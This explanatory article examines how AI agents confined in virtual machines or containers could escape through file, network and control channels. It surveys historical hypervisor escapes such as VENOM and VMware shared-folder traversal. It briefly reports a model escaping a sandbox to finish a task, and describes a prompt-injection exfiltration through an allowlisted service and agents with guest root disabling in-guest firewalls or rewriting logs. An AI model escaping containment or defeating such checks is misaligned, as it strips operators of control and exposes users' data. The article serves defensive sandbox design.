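# Host-guest communication channels as the weak point in containing AI agents

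## What a contained agent shares with its host

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, runs shell commands, installs software and rewrites programs, often unsupervised for long stretches. It may do damage by mistake or by following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Developers therefore often confine an agent to a separate environment and let it work more freely there. The guest is the environment in which the agent's code runs. The host is the machine that runs the guest, together with the software on that machine that needs protection from the agent.

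A useful guest cannot be completely sealed off from its host, because the agent needs files to work on, usually a network, and some way to receive instructions. Every path that carries data or requests between guest and host is a host-guest channel. A hostile or over-eager agent can escape through these channels, gaining access to the host, or to something beyond it, that the containment should have denied. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company's own models "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

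### How a virtual machine runs

A virtual machine gives the guest what looks like a whole computer. The guest boots its own kernel, the core of an operating system, and that kernel manages memory, processes and devices as if it had sole control of the hardware.

Little of a virtual machine is simulated. Since the mid-2000s ordinary processors have had a guest mode, in which they execute the guest's instructions directly. *kvm* (Kivity, Kamay and colleagues, 2007) describes the Linux version as three nested loops. In the innermost loop, the processor runs guest code until it meets a privileged instruction, a fault or an interrupt from outside. It then leaves guest mode, reports the reason and hands control to the hypervisor, the layer that runs the guest and intercepts its privileged actions. On Linux the hypervisor is KVM, a part of the host's kernel. In the middle loop, KVM handles what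 it can, such as a memory fault, and returns the processor to guest mode. If the guest was trying to use a device, KVM passes the request to the outermost loop, which runs in an ordinary program on the host called the virtual machine monitor. The monitor works out what the virtual device should do and, where necessary, uses real hardware to do it, for example by sending a packet over the physical network card.

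Many writers, including Kivity and colleagues, use "hypervisor" and "virtual machine monitor" interchangeably. Distinguishing them is helpful for security because the monitor interprets most of the guest's requests. QEMU, the best-known monitor, can emulate many kinds of disks, network cards and other hardware.

Imitating real hardware is slow because each access may force the processor out of guest mode. Virtio is a standard for devices that don't copy a physical model. Its specification, OASIS's *Virtual I/O Device (VIRTIO) Version 1.2* (2022), is meant to provide one common mechanism in place of "boutique" ones for each system. Guest and host share a region of memory. To send a packet, the guest's driver writes it into a buffer, adds a descriptor of that buffer to a queue and signals the host, as *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) explains. The host's half of the device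 finds the buffer through the descriptor, processes the request, writes any reply into a second buffer that the guest supplied, and signals back. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Virtio on Linux*, a descriptor is 16 bytes long and holds an address, a length, flags and the number of the next descriptor in the chain. The guest chooses all of these values, so the host's code has to handle absurd ones from a hostile guest.

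### Containers and the shared kernel

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. The kernel restricts the group's view of files, other processes and the network, and limits the resources the group can use. When code in a container opens a file, it calls the host's kernel directly.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the monitor that Amazon built for its cloud services, describes the trade-off this creates. An operator can block some system calls, the requests by which programs ask a kernel for service, but each blocked call may break a program that needs it. A trivial Linux program uses 15 different calls, and a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224 to run without problems. A virtual machine avoids this particular trade-off. The guest can have its full kernel with every call available, because the host treats that kernel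 as untrusted anyway.

The comparison is about attack surface, meaning all the code and permissions that a hostile guest can reach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *attack surface* as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Virtual machines do not necessarily have a small attack surface. Agache and colleagues report that QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code and KVM another 120,000. One response is to run microVMs on monitors that offer only a few devices.

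Line counts are a limited measure of risk, though. In *Poacher turned gamekeeper*, a review of eight years spent breaking hypervisors, Wojtczuk (2014) thought comparing them was nearly useless because nobody can easily tell how much of the code handles hostile input. Wojtczuk preferred to ask how much untrusted input the host must process and how complex it is, but admitted that this is also hard to measure. The review listed five routes out of a virtual machine: faults in the processor, faults in the hypervisor's small core, device emulators, other host services such as shared folders, and physical devices that the host hands over to the guest. Wojtczuk knew of no successful escape through a processor fault and considered the core too small to hold many bugs. There had been many cases involving device emulators, and a break-in to a shared-folder service was usually fatal to the host's security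 because the service ran with high privileges. The Spectre attacks of 2018 later made processors look less dependable, but the emphasis on emulators and services, both of which exist to serve channels, still seems right.

### Files, network and control

Host-guest channels fall into three families according to what people use them for.

File channels carry work into and out of the guest. The host may attach a disk image, copy files across, or share one of its own directories through a device such as virtio-fs, so that guest and host can access the same files.

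The guest uses network channels to reach packages and services, usually including the language model itself, which tends to run in a provider's data centre. The host forwards this traffic and may filter it, commonly with an egress allowlist, a list of the only destinations the guest may contact.

Control channels start the guest, instruct the agent, show what it is doing and stop it. They are easy to overlook, and include terminal windows, shared clipboards and the virtual machine monitor's management console. QEMU's *Security* chapter warns that console commands can make QEMU open arbitrary files on the host or start other programs, so only a trusted user or management program should have access to the console. Vsock, a direct socket between guest and host that needs no network, is a narrower choice. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in microVMs, relies on vsock so that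 the host can offer the guest only the channels it chooses.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, divides traffic by destination. Southbound traffic goes to the host and can endanger its files and programs. Northbound traffic goes to any other machine. It can leak the guest's data or make the guest a base for attacks on outsiders, so a channel may do serious harm without harming the host.

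### One bug fix, crossing by crossing

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a repository on the developer's laptop. The agent runs in a virtual machine on the same laptop and uses a model that is a paid service hosted elsewhere. The job crosses the virtual machine's boundary at least eight times.

| Crossing | Family | What the host must parse or permit | Loss if the crossing goes |
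|---|---|---|---|
| Start the guest | Control | Parse a configuration and a disk image; grant memory and processor time | There is no guest |
| Describe the bug | Control | Pass the developer's text into the guest | The agent has no task |
| Read the repository | File | Parse file names and read requests; permit reads in the project directory | The developer copies files in by hand, and the copies go stale |
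| Consult the model | Network | Permit a connection to the provider, carrying prompts and source code | The model must run inside the guest, on whatever hardware the guest has |
| Install packages | Network | Check each destination; permit downloads | The agent can build only what the disk image already supports |
| Show progress | Control | Parse terminal output and perhaps clipboard contents | The developer cannot correct the agent midway |
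| Return the fix | File or network | Permit changes to the project directory, or an upload to the code-hosting service with the developer's credential | The fix stays in the guest |
| Stop the guest | Control | End the monitor's process | A runaway agent keeps running |

The table has no row for running the tests, which is often the slowest part of the job. The processor executes the tests in guest mode, so they require little from the host beyond routine disk requests.

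Outbound network access and a writable project directory pose the plainest risks, but they are also among the hardest channels to give up. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, warns that any sandbox with outbound network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that any sandbox with a writable project directory lets the agent modify the code there. A coding agent has to modify code to do its job, however. The guide adds that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

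Developers can still move or narrow a channel between host and guest. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues more limited credentials for use inside it. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes KVM-Agent, an open-source setup that shares no host directory with the guest. Users export the results they want, and the host quarantines the retrieved files. This sacrifices some convenience, and Nagashima did not make the same tradeoff for every channel. KVM-Agent keeps a shared clipboard, mainly for moving login addresses from the guest to the host's browser, although the guest may then see whatever else the user has copied. It also leaves internet access open by default so that agents can fetch software and data.

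Such compromises matter because users can always run agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, and some of those with experience of sandboxes found sharing files with the host cumbersome. The percentage is a rough estimate because the sample was small and recruited largely through personal and university networks. Still, it suggests that a designer who closes a channel should consider what people will do instead.

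### Lampson's confinement problem

Both the idea of closing every channel and the objection to it are old. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. The simplest sufficient rule was total isolation, under which a confined program cannot call any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical" because it would forbid even ordinary requests to the operating system.

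Lampson then sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service writes data that another program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill, in which a dishonest service could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are effects not intended as communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine. Lampson suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might only limit how much data covert channels carry. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

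Lampson's 1973 confinement problem concerned leaked data, but the owner of a host running an agent in a virtual machine must also worry about losing control of the host. A coding agent also has far more legitimate output than the bill in Lampson's example. His rule that any program called by a confined program must be either trustworthy or confined itself applies almost unchanged to a virtual machine monitor, because the guest calls it.

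### Implementation flaws and excess authority

A channel can fail in two ways. It can have an implementation flaw, which is a bug in the code that serves it, or it can grant excess authority, which means that it works as built but allows the guest more than anyone intended.

VirtualBox, a desktop virtualization program, had a clear implementation flaw in its shared-folder service, which is supposed to confine the guest to one directory. Wojtczuk found that on Linux hosts the service checked file names incorrectly, so a guest with a writable shared folder could use directory traversal to reach arbitrary files on the host. The vendor fixed the flaw in July 2014. As a design lesson, Wojtczuk pointed out that the host's code converted several file name formats when it could have left the conversions to the guest and accepted only one narrow format.

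An incident that Anthropic described in 2026 illustrates excess authority. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran behind an egress allowlist that included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder instructed the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account on that service. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the list. By Anthropic's account, the sandbox worked perfectly, yet the data was exfiltrated.

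The two problems need different repairs. VirtualBox could correct its check without taking anything away from honest users. Correcting the destination check would not have helped Anthropic, because it already correctly determined whether a destination was approved. Someone had to decide which uses of an approved service the agent really needed and block the rest. Such decisions can take something away from users, which is probably one reason excess authority persists.

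### Rules inside and outside the guest

If the agent, or an attacker who has taken it over, has guest root (full administrative control inside the guest), that should not by itself give it any control of the host. Several designs from 2026 start by assuming this level of access. Prasakis treats the agent as fully privileged inside the sandbox and considers the reason it turned hostile immaterial. Nagashima actually grants the agent administrator rights, since it may have to install a compiler or repair broken dependencies.

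If an agent has root in the guest, any rule the guest enforces on itself is only a default. KVM-Agent's guest has a firewall that blocks addresses on the user's local network, which is useful against accidents. But as Nagashima points out, an agent with guest root can change or disable it, so a network restriction that has to survive full compromise must be enforced outside the guest. Activity logs are poor evidence of what the agent did if guest root can rewrite them. The agent can also steal any credential inside the guest and use it for whatever that credential allows.

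In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare agents with an ordinary computer, where the kernel runs at a level that programs cannot alter and restricts what they can do. They examined four widely used general-purpose agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level where they processed input. An attacker who gains control at that level can also defeat the file-access check.

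Moving a rule to the host enlarges the attack surface, because the program that enforces the rule must now read requests from a hostile guest. QEMU's developers apply the principle of least privilege, under which the monitor should have access only to what the guest can already access, so that a guest that breaks into the monitor gains nothing. They concede that this is not fully achievable, because QEMU needs to make host system calls that guests cannot make. Operators therefore run QEMU as an unprivileged user and can have the host's kernel refuse system calls that QEMU does not need. Abdollahi and colleagues also distrust the host, and put enforcement in a second virtual machine that the processor's hardware and firmware isolate from both the agent and the host.

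Neither arrangement helps when the rule itself is too permissive. An egress allowlist on the host can withstand an agent with root access in the guest and still allow every upload to an approved service, regardless of who owns the receiving account.

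## VMware's shared folders and QEMU's floppy drive

Researchers were breaking out of virtual machines long before anyone ran AI agents in them. The escapes below begin in 2007, and all of them involve implementation flaws. In most, the host's code acted on a guest's request without checking it properly.

### Shared folders, 2007 and 2008

VMware Workstation runs virtual machines on a desktop computer. Its shared-folder feature lets a user choose a folder on the host and open it from inside the guest. To read or write a file there, the guest sends a request containing the file's name. A VMware process on the host carries out the request with the permissions of the user who started Workstation, so it has to check that every name leads somewhere inside the chosen folder. The standard way to escape the folder is path traversal, in which a name contains "..", the usual symbol for the folder one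 level up.

iDefense (2007), a security company, disclosed in April of that year that VMware's check on file names did not work. Code in the guest could read or write files anywhere on the host that the user could. The flaw exposed anyone who had shared at least one folder. Workstation switched the feature on by default but shared no folder until the user picked one, and a folder marked read-only allowed reading but no writing. Leaving VMware's add-on software out of the guest was no protection, because malicious code could send requests to the host without it. VMware fixed the flaw in new versions of the program.

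VMware's first fix lasted less than a year. While writing an exploit for the 2007 flaw, Gerardo Richarte of Core Security noticed that the fix had left its cause in place. According to Core Security's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in VMware's Shared Folders Implementation* (2008), the host searched each name for the two dots before converting it to the text encoding that Windows uses. The fix made the conversion reject malformed text but kept this order, so a well-formed name could still pass the check and then turn into a forbidden one. Core Security's researchers thought the check belonged after all conversions, immediately before the call to the host's file system.

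This second flaw affected Workstation and two related desktop products, Player and ACE, on Windows hosts. VMware explained that its ESX server product was safe because it had no shared folders. Core Security reported the problem in October 2007, and VMware published its advisory and fixes in March 2008, after several postponements. In the meantime, users could protect themselves by turning off shared folders, but they then needed another way to move their files.

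After finding the similar flaw in VirtualBox, Wojtczuk recommended that developers, where possible, use the operating system's facilities for confining a process to one directory instead of writing their own name checks. If they must write a check, the guest should clean up each name first so that the host can refuse any name that still contains the two dots. The problem remains relevant because current sandboxes such as Kata Containers and BoxLite also share host directories with their guests.

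### Cloudburst, 2009

A desktop virtual machine also needs a screen, so the guest sends drawing requests to a virtual graphics card, and a process on the host carries them out. In April 2009 the security company Immunity released Cloudburst, an exploit by Kostya Kortchinsky that attacked VMware's display code. Aitel (2009) reported in Immunity's announcement that it could take over a Windows Vista host from inside a guest. VMware had already patched the current versions of Workstation and Player.

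Wojtczuk traced Cloudburst to an integer overflow, a calculation that comes out wrong because its result is too large for the space reserved for it. The overflow let the guest read and write all of the host process's memory. Most escapes are harder because hosts usually randomize where programs sit in memory, so an attacker tends to need one flaw to discover the layout and another to change the memory's contents. Wojtczuk considered Cloudburst a rare exception because a single flaw allowed both.

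Aitel wrote that ESX was not vulnerable "to my knowledge", but *CVE-2009-1244 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists several versions of ESX and ESXi alongside VMware's desktop products. The database is probably right, since Aitel was hedging in an early email. If so, the display flaw affected servers, which the shared-folder flaws had not. It was also harder to work around, because people can manage without a shared folder for a few weeks, but a desktop virtual machine is of little use without a display.

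### Why emulators and services break

Wojtczuk's 2014 review described five routes out of a virtual machine. It did not rank them, but it gave the most reason to worry about device emulators and services such as shared folders, because they had poor security records and ran with high privileges on the host.

Several of the review's older cases involved code that the host had little need to run. In 2011 researchers described a flaw in how QEMU handled a guest's request to unplug a virtual device. Very few users needed this feature, yet it put everyone else at risk, and Wojtczuk thought QEMU should have disabled it by default. A 2007 case concerned Xen, an open-source hypervisor in which one privileged virtual machine, Dom0, administers the others. To start a guest, a program in Dom0 read the guest's disk to find the kernel. A hostile guest could corrupt that disk, reboot, and attack the program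 as it read. Xen's developers had an alternative that read the disk from inside the guest, where a successful attack gained nothing.

Wojtczuk also pointed out that a guest needs some virtual hardware only while it boots. An operator can boot the guest with everything attached, save its state, and restore it with the unneeded parts disconnected before it handles anything hostile. For emulators that must keep running, he proposed putting each guest's emulator in a small virtual machine of its own. A guest that broke into the emulator would then gain control of only that small machine.

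He was less keen on using the host's operating system to restrict the emulator. He argued that anyone who trusted an operating system to isolate hostile code would not need a hypervisor. This seems too strict. Elsewhere in the review, he recommended running an ordinary sandbox inside a virtual machine because an attacker would have to break both. The same reasoning supports a second barrier around the emulator, even an imperfect one.

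### VENOM, 2015

On May 13, 2015, less than a year after the review, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. CrowdStrike named it VENOM, for Virtualized Environment Neglected Operations Manipulation.

A floppy disk controller is the chip that operates the floppy drives in an old PC. QEMU imitated one because it imitates whole computers, so that an unmodified operating system finds the hardware it expects. The device also once had practical uses, such as loading extra drivers while installing older versions of Windows. By 2015, few people running a cloud server would have had any reason to use one.

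The guest sends the controller commands one byte at a time, and QEMU collects the bytes in a 512-byte buffer. QEMU did not check its position in the buffer against the buffer's size. It relied on each command's handler to reset the position to zero when the command finished. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* explains that 30 of the controller's 32 command handlers did this immediately, but in the other two the reset came late or might not happen. The guest could therefore write past the end of the buffer into other parts of QEMU's memory. This is a buffer overflow, a common software flaw, and a bounds check would have prevented it.

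A successful attacker could run code on the host with the privileges of the QEMU process. Matousek (2015) wrote in *VENOM, don't get bitten*, an analysis for the Linux company Red Hat, that in the worst case those privileges would give the attacker full administrative control of the host. Matousek believed such an attack was possible but had not yet seen a working one.

Virtual machines were exposed even when administrators left the floppy drive out of the configuration, because the flaw was in the drive's controller. QEMU could emulate two families of PC chipset, and both included a connection for older devices that made the controller accessible to the guest. Matousek noted that this happened whether or not the configuration mentioned a floppy disk. An administrator who found nothing about floppy disks in a guest's settings could therefore reasonably conclude that the guest had no such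 device.

Neglect also helped the bug survive. It was 11 years old when Help Net Security reported it in *11-year-old VM escape bug opens host machines to compromise*. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher whom CrowdStrike consulted before the disclosure, told Hackett (2015), in *‘Venom’ vulnerability*, that "no one thought to audit it". Anyone could read QEMU's code during that time, but people looking for flaws had little reason to start with a device that hardly anyone used.

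The flaw affected KVM and Xen guests that used QEMU's virtual hardware, as well as VirtualBox, which had borrowed the controller's code. CrowdStrike estimated that it could put thousands of organizations and millions of users at risk. VMware's products and Microsoft's Hyper-V did not use QEMU's controller and were unaffected. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, also listed the emulator Bochs as safe. AWS's *XSA Security Advisory CVE-2015-3456* (2015) told customers that their data and virtual machines were not at risk, but gave no reason.

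Some Xen users were safe as well. Xen Project's *Privilege escalation via emulated floppy disk drive* (2015) warned that Xen's default configuration was vulnerable, but exempted ARM systems and paravirtualized guests. A paravirtualized guest has a kernel adapted to run under a hypervisor. It makes requests through interfaces designed for that purpose, so it doesn't need an emulated PC.

Xen could also run the emulator in a separate virtual machine, as Wojtczuk had recommended. A guest that exploited VENOM would then have gained control of only that machine. However, this option worked only with Xen's older version of QEMU. Xen Project let public clouds install the patch before the disclosure date but forbade them to switch this option on early, because customers might have noticed the change from inside their guests and guessed that a flaw was about to become public.

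*CVE-2015-3456 qemu* (Prpič, 2015), an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, lists a report of the QEMU bug on May 5 and the first updates on May 13, the day of the disclosure. Updates for some other releases followed over the next two weeks. This was much faster than VMware's fix, which took five months in 2007 and 2008. The QEMU patch removed no useful function, although operators may have had to restart machines to apply it. Most cloud customers would also have lost nothing if the floppy controller had been removed altogether, and its removal would have protected them from the next bug in the same code.

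Matousek also suggested restricting the QEMU process with the host's own security features, which might limit the damage after a break-in, and not giving untrusted users administrator rights inside guests. The second measure is hard to apply to AI agents, which often have root access inside the guest by design.

CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch told Hackett that VENOM was potentially much worse than Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that had exposed data on a large share of the world's web servers. Kaminsky was calmer, saying that such bugs "happen from time to time". Geffner had seen no attacks when the flaw was disclosed. Kaminsky's long-term advice was to pay for cloud hardware that no other customer shares. This would do little for a developer who runs an agent on a laptop, because the files at risk are the developer's own.

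### Counting flaws by component

Four famous cases can't show where hypervisors usually fail. For NIST, Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues (2019) counted flaws by the hypervisor function in which they occurred, in *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data*. They searched the National Vulnerability Database for entries from 2016 and 2017 containing the words "Xen" or "KVM" and found 83 flaws for Xen and 20 for KVM.

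| Function | Xen | KVM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory management | 34 | 5 |
| Devices and networking | 24 | 4 |
| Virtual processors | 6 | 4 |
| Interrupts and timers | 7 | 3 |
| Local and remote management software | 8 | 0 |
| Direct requests from the guest's kernel to the hypervisor | 3 | 1 |
| Handling of exits from guest mode | 1 | 2 |
| Add-ons | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 83 | 20 |

Devices had the second most flaws in Xen, after memory management, and tied for second with virtual processors in KVM. If memory, processors, interrupts, kernel requests and exits all count as the hypervisor's core, the core accounted for 51 of the 83 Xen flaws and 15 of the 20 KVM flaws. This appears to contradict Wojtczuk's view that the core is too small to hold many bugs.

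But in a 2021 article about KVM, Wilhelm, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, wrote that the large majority of disclosed vulnerabilities and every publicly available exploit affected QEMU and its virtual devices.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A search for "KVM" misses any database entry that mentions only QEMU, so the NIST count probably understates device flaws on KVM systems, perhaps by a lot. The count also includes many flaws that would not allow an escape. The most common effect was denial of service, such as crashing the host, which was possible with 48 of the Xen flaws and 17 of the KVM flaws. Only eight Xen flaws and two KVM flaws allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code. Wilhelm was summarizing published write-ups and exploits, and gave no figures. Researchers may also have written more about QEMU because it was easier to attack. Wilhelm's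 description is a better guide to how people had escaped from KVM by 2021, but the NIST count shows that the core had plenty of bugs too.

Virtio and other devices that don't copy real hardware can spare the host a lot of old code, but the new code may still have bugs. In the NIST figures, 19 of Xen's 24 device flaws were in paravirtualized devices, which work on a similar principle. All four of KVM's were in imitations of physical hardware. Chandramouli and colleagues attributed the difference to the kind of device that each hypervisor's users normally choose.

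### Flaws in the core

A flaw in the hypervisor's core is worse for the host than a flaw in a device. Chandramouli and colleagues reproduced attacks on two flaws in Xen's memory management, from 2016 and 2017. In each case, Xen failed to check a guest's memory request properly, which let the guest take control of Dom0. Both flaws affected paravirtualized guests, which VENOM had not affected. These guests ran without an emulated PC but relied on complicated memory-management code in the hypervisor.

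Wilhelm's article described a flaw in KVM itself, in its support for nested virtualization, which allows a guest to run virtual machines of its own. On AMD processors, this requires KVM to read a control structure that the guest has prepared. KVM checked the structure in the guest's memory before copying it, so the guest could change it between the check and the copy. Wilhelm showed that this could lead to full control of the host. As far as he knew, his article was the first public account of an escape from KVM that did not depend on a bug in QEMU or a similar program. Few real systems were at risk, since the flaw became exploitable only in a recent kernel version and developers fixed it about five months later.

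He gave three reasons why attackers would value such a flaw. First, an operator can restrict a monitor so that breaking into it achieves little, but KVM is part of the host's kernel, which nothing else on the host can restrict. Second, developers had begun to write new monitors such as Firecracker in Rust, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors found in older monitors, so device flaws were likely to become rarer. Third, the same KVM flaw can work against hosts with quite different monitors, including the private ones that large cloud companies use.

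### The record since 2025

Researchers demonstrated the escapes described so far. In March 2025 attackers were already using them. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), an advisory from the company that now owns VMware, disclosed three flaws and reported signs that attackers had exploited all of them:

- The most serious was in VMCI, a direct communication channel between guest and host that does roughly the job of vsock. The host checked a value and used it later, after it could have changed. An administrator in the guest could run code in the VMX process, VMware's equivalent of the QEMU process.
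- A flaw in ESXi, the current server product, let code in the VMX process write to the ESXi kernel and so escape the sandbox around that process.
- The third was in HGFS, the component behind shared folders. It allowed a guest administrator to read parts of the VMX process's memory.

Broadcom issued patches for all three flaws but had no workarounds. The HGFS flaw affected ESXi as well as the desktop products. In 2008, VMware could say that its server line was safe from shared-folder bugs because it lacked the feature, but by 2025 it no longer could.

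The attackers may have had a long head start. The security company Huntress used file timestamps to date an exploit toolkit for these flaws to about February 2024, SecurityWeek reported. Timestamps are easy to fake, so the date is tentative. The toolkit supported 155 builds of ESXi, including old versions that have no fix. Ransomware groups later began exploiting the ESXi kernel flaw too, according to the incident-response company Arete.

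Another serious flaw in VMware's shared folders feature, HGFS, emerged in September 2026. SC Media's *Broadcom patches critical VMware Workstation and Fusion VM escape vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in HGFS and an integer overflow in VMware's virtual network adapter. Either could let a guest administrator run code on the host, and Broadcom fixed both in version 26H1u1. HGFS has now had serious flaws over a span of 19 years. VMware still offers the feature, presumably because people who work in virtual machines want access to their files.

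The core also began to look less dependable in 2026. In June, Antipov (2026), in *Арендовал виртуалку*, reported ITScape, a KVM flaw that had gone unnoticed for two years and could give someone renting a virtual machine root access on the host. Januscape followed in July. It let a guest break out to its host (Dobler, 2026, *KVM-Lücke Januscape*) and affected both Intel and AMD processors (Krčmář, *Januscape*).

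A third case followed in November, again in KVM's support for nested virtualization on AMD processors. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of Terra Security rented a virtual machine from the cloud company DigitalOcean and read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from inside it. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines. KVM had failed to restore a pointer to the table that confines each guest to its own memory, leaving the pointer aimed at memory the kernel had already freed. Developers had introduced the mistake in 2022 while fixing a different security flaw.

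Operators could update the kernel or switch nested virtualization off. Many cloud companies had never enabled it on AMD machines, so they were not vulnerable. Switching it off doesn't affect customers who don't nest virtual machines, but it rules out any sandbox that needs to start a virtual machine inside a rented one.

After three serious KVM flaws in six months, it is hard to call such flaws rare. Part of the increase may come from more people looking for them, since companies now pay for these discoveries. Yomtov, for example, reported his finding through DigitalOcean's bug bounty programme.

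PwnEscape, another flaw found in 2026, was in neither the core nor the device emulators. The researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed it in October and earned a $50,000 bounty. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) locates the flaw in the Linux host's ordinary networking code, more precisely than *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* (Wallen), which calls it a KVM flaw. A guest sends packets through its virtio network device along with information about their checksums, the values used to detect errors in transit. The host's networking code relied on that information after it had finished validating the packet. This let a guest read host memory and, in Yibelo's own laboratory, run code as root on the host.

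The guest's data had passed through the virtual device and caused damage deeper in the host. A monitor with fewer or better-written devices does not necessarily prevent this, because outbound packets may still have to pass through the host's kernel. In November, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported that researchers had used the same bug to escape from Firecracker, a monitor whose developers had deliberately included few devices.

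## Firecracker and its short list of devices

Amazon built Firecracker to run its cloud customers' code, and its use for AI agents came later. Amazon's Lambda service runs small programs, called functions, in response to events such as web requests. Agache and colleagues explain that Lambda at first put each function in a container and each customer in a separate virtual machine. The designers disliked the trade-off between security and compatibility that containers impose, and had trouble packing work efficiently into virtual machines of fixed size. They wanted a virtual machine for every function, but a server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 of the smallest functions, so each virtual machine had to add almost no overhead. They kept KVM and replaced QEMU with a new monitor, Firecracker, which was released as open source in late 2018.

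### What Firecracker leaves out

QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices, including USB, video and audio hardware. Because it supports so many, cloud guests could reach the floppy controller that contained the VENOM bug. Firecracker's developers started from crosvm, Google's virtual machine monitor for Chrome OS, and mostly removed code, including its USB and graphics drivers and its support for the 9P file-sharing protocol. By 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU.

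Firecracker gave each guest a network card, a disk, a serial port for text and a keyboard controller. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* describes the keyboard as having one button. The guest needed this reset key to shut itself down because Firecracker had no power-management device. The keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines of code, the serial port about 250 and the disk about 1,400.

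Firecracker also had no BIOS, no graphics, no PCI bus (the standard connection for devices in a PC) and no way to give a guest direct access to physical hardware. It could not boot Windows or move a running guest to another host. Typical Lambda functions need none of this. The announcement stated the policy: "If it's not clearly required for our mission, we won't build it."

Firecracker stays small largely by relying on Linux. It passes disk requests to the host's kernel, uses the kernel's virtual network interfaces, and leaves the kernel to allocate processor time and memory. Agache and colleagues argue that good schedulers can take decades to get right and that Amazon's staff already knew how to run Linux. They acknowledge that relying on Linux means trusting more code. The 50,000 lines therefore cover only the code that Amazon wrote, and a guest's requests can also reach code in the host's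 kernel.

### Rust, the filter and the jail

Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, which provides the kind of bounds check that was missing in VENOM. This protection has gaps because a monitor has to work directly with memory the guest controls, and Rust allows some of those operations only in code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for getting them right.

The next layer of protection limits what a guest can do if it takes over the monitor anyway. A companion program called the jailer sets up a restricted environment and starts Firecracker inside it. The directory available to Firecracker contains little more than its own program file, a network interface and the guest's disk image. The jailer also cuts Firecracker off from the host's other processes and gives up administrator privileges.

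Finally, a filter limits which requests Firecracker can make to the host's kernel. In 2020 it allowed 24 system calls, with restrictions on their arguments, and 30 device-control requests, most of which KVM requires. QEMU can need up to 270 system calls. Firecracker's filter is easier to write than one for a container, because it applies to one program, and its developers know which calls it needs.

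*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that run AI-written code, including E2B, which uses Firecracker. E2B's filter was the strictest of those measured, but it allowed 55 system calls, more than twice as many as the 2020 list, presumably because Firecracker now does more. In the tests, Firecracker used 13 different calls, whether the guest ran a trivial command or loaded a data-analysis library.

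They also found that E2B's Firecracker process ran as root on the host, with all of root's privileges. An attacker who took over the process would still be restricted by the filter, but would have the privileges that the jailer is supposed to remove. Whoever deploys Firecracker decides how much of the outer protection to use, so a deployment may not include the whole design that Agache and colleagues described.

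### Start time, memory and scale

Firecracker can start a guest and begin running the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds, and one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. Agache and colleagues measured how much memory each monitor used beyond what it gave the guest. Firecracker used about 3 megabytes and QEMU about 131. Cloud Hypervisor, a similar monitor also written in Rust, used about 13.

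The quick starts depend on a stripped-down guest kernel. The standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel took another 900 milliseconds to start, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker does not have. Disk access was slow, as a guest could make only about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. The developers expected to improve this, but such a limit could slow an agent searching a large repository. Network traffic was also slower, with a single incoming stream reaching roughly 15 gigabits per second, compared with 24 for QEMU.

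None of this prevented wide use. By 2020 Firecracker was handling trillions of Lambda requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers.

For a developer with one agent, saving 128 megabytes hardly matters. The fast start is more useful because it makes discarding a guest after each task practical, which also removes anything an attacker has left there. Lambda instead reuses a microVM for many requests to the same function, but never for a different function, and replaces it within 12 hours.

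Firecracker also needs a Linux host with KVM. Amazon runs it directly on physical servers. Running it inside a rented virtual machine requires nested virtualization, the part of KVM where Wilhelm and Yomtov found flaws.

### Files without a shared folder

Firecracker's lack of a shared folder affects coding agents most. The documentation for crosvm, Firecracker's parent project, explains how to set up a virtio-fs directory in which files added by either the host or the guest appear on both sides. Agache and colleagues chose to give the guest a disk instead "as a security consideration". Filesystem code is large and complicated, and a guest that has only a disk cannot reach much of the host's.

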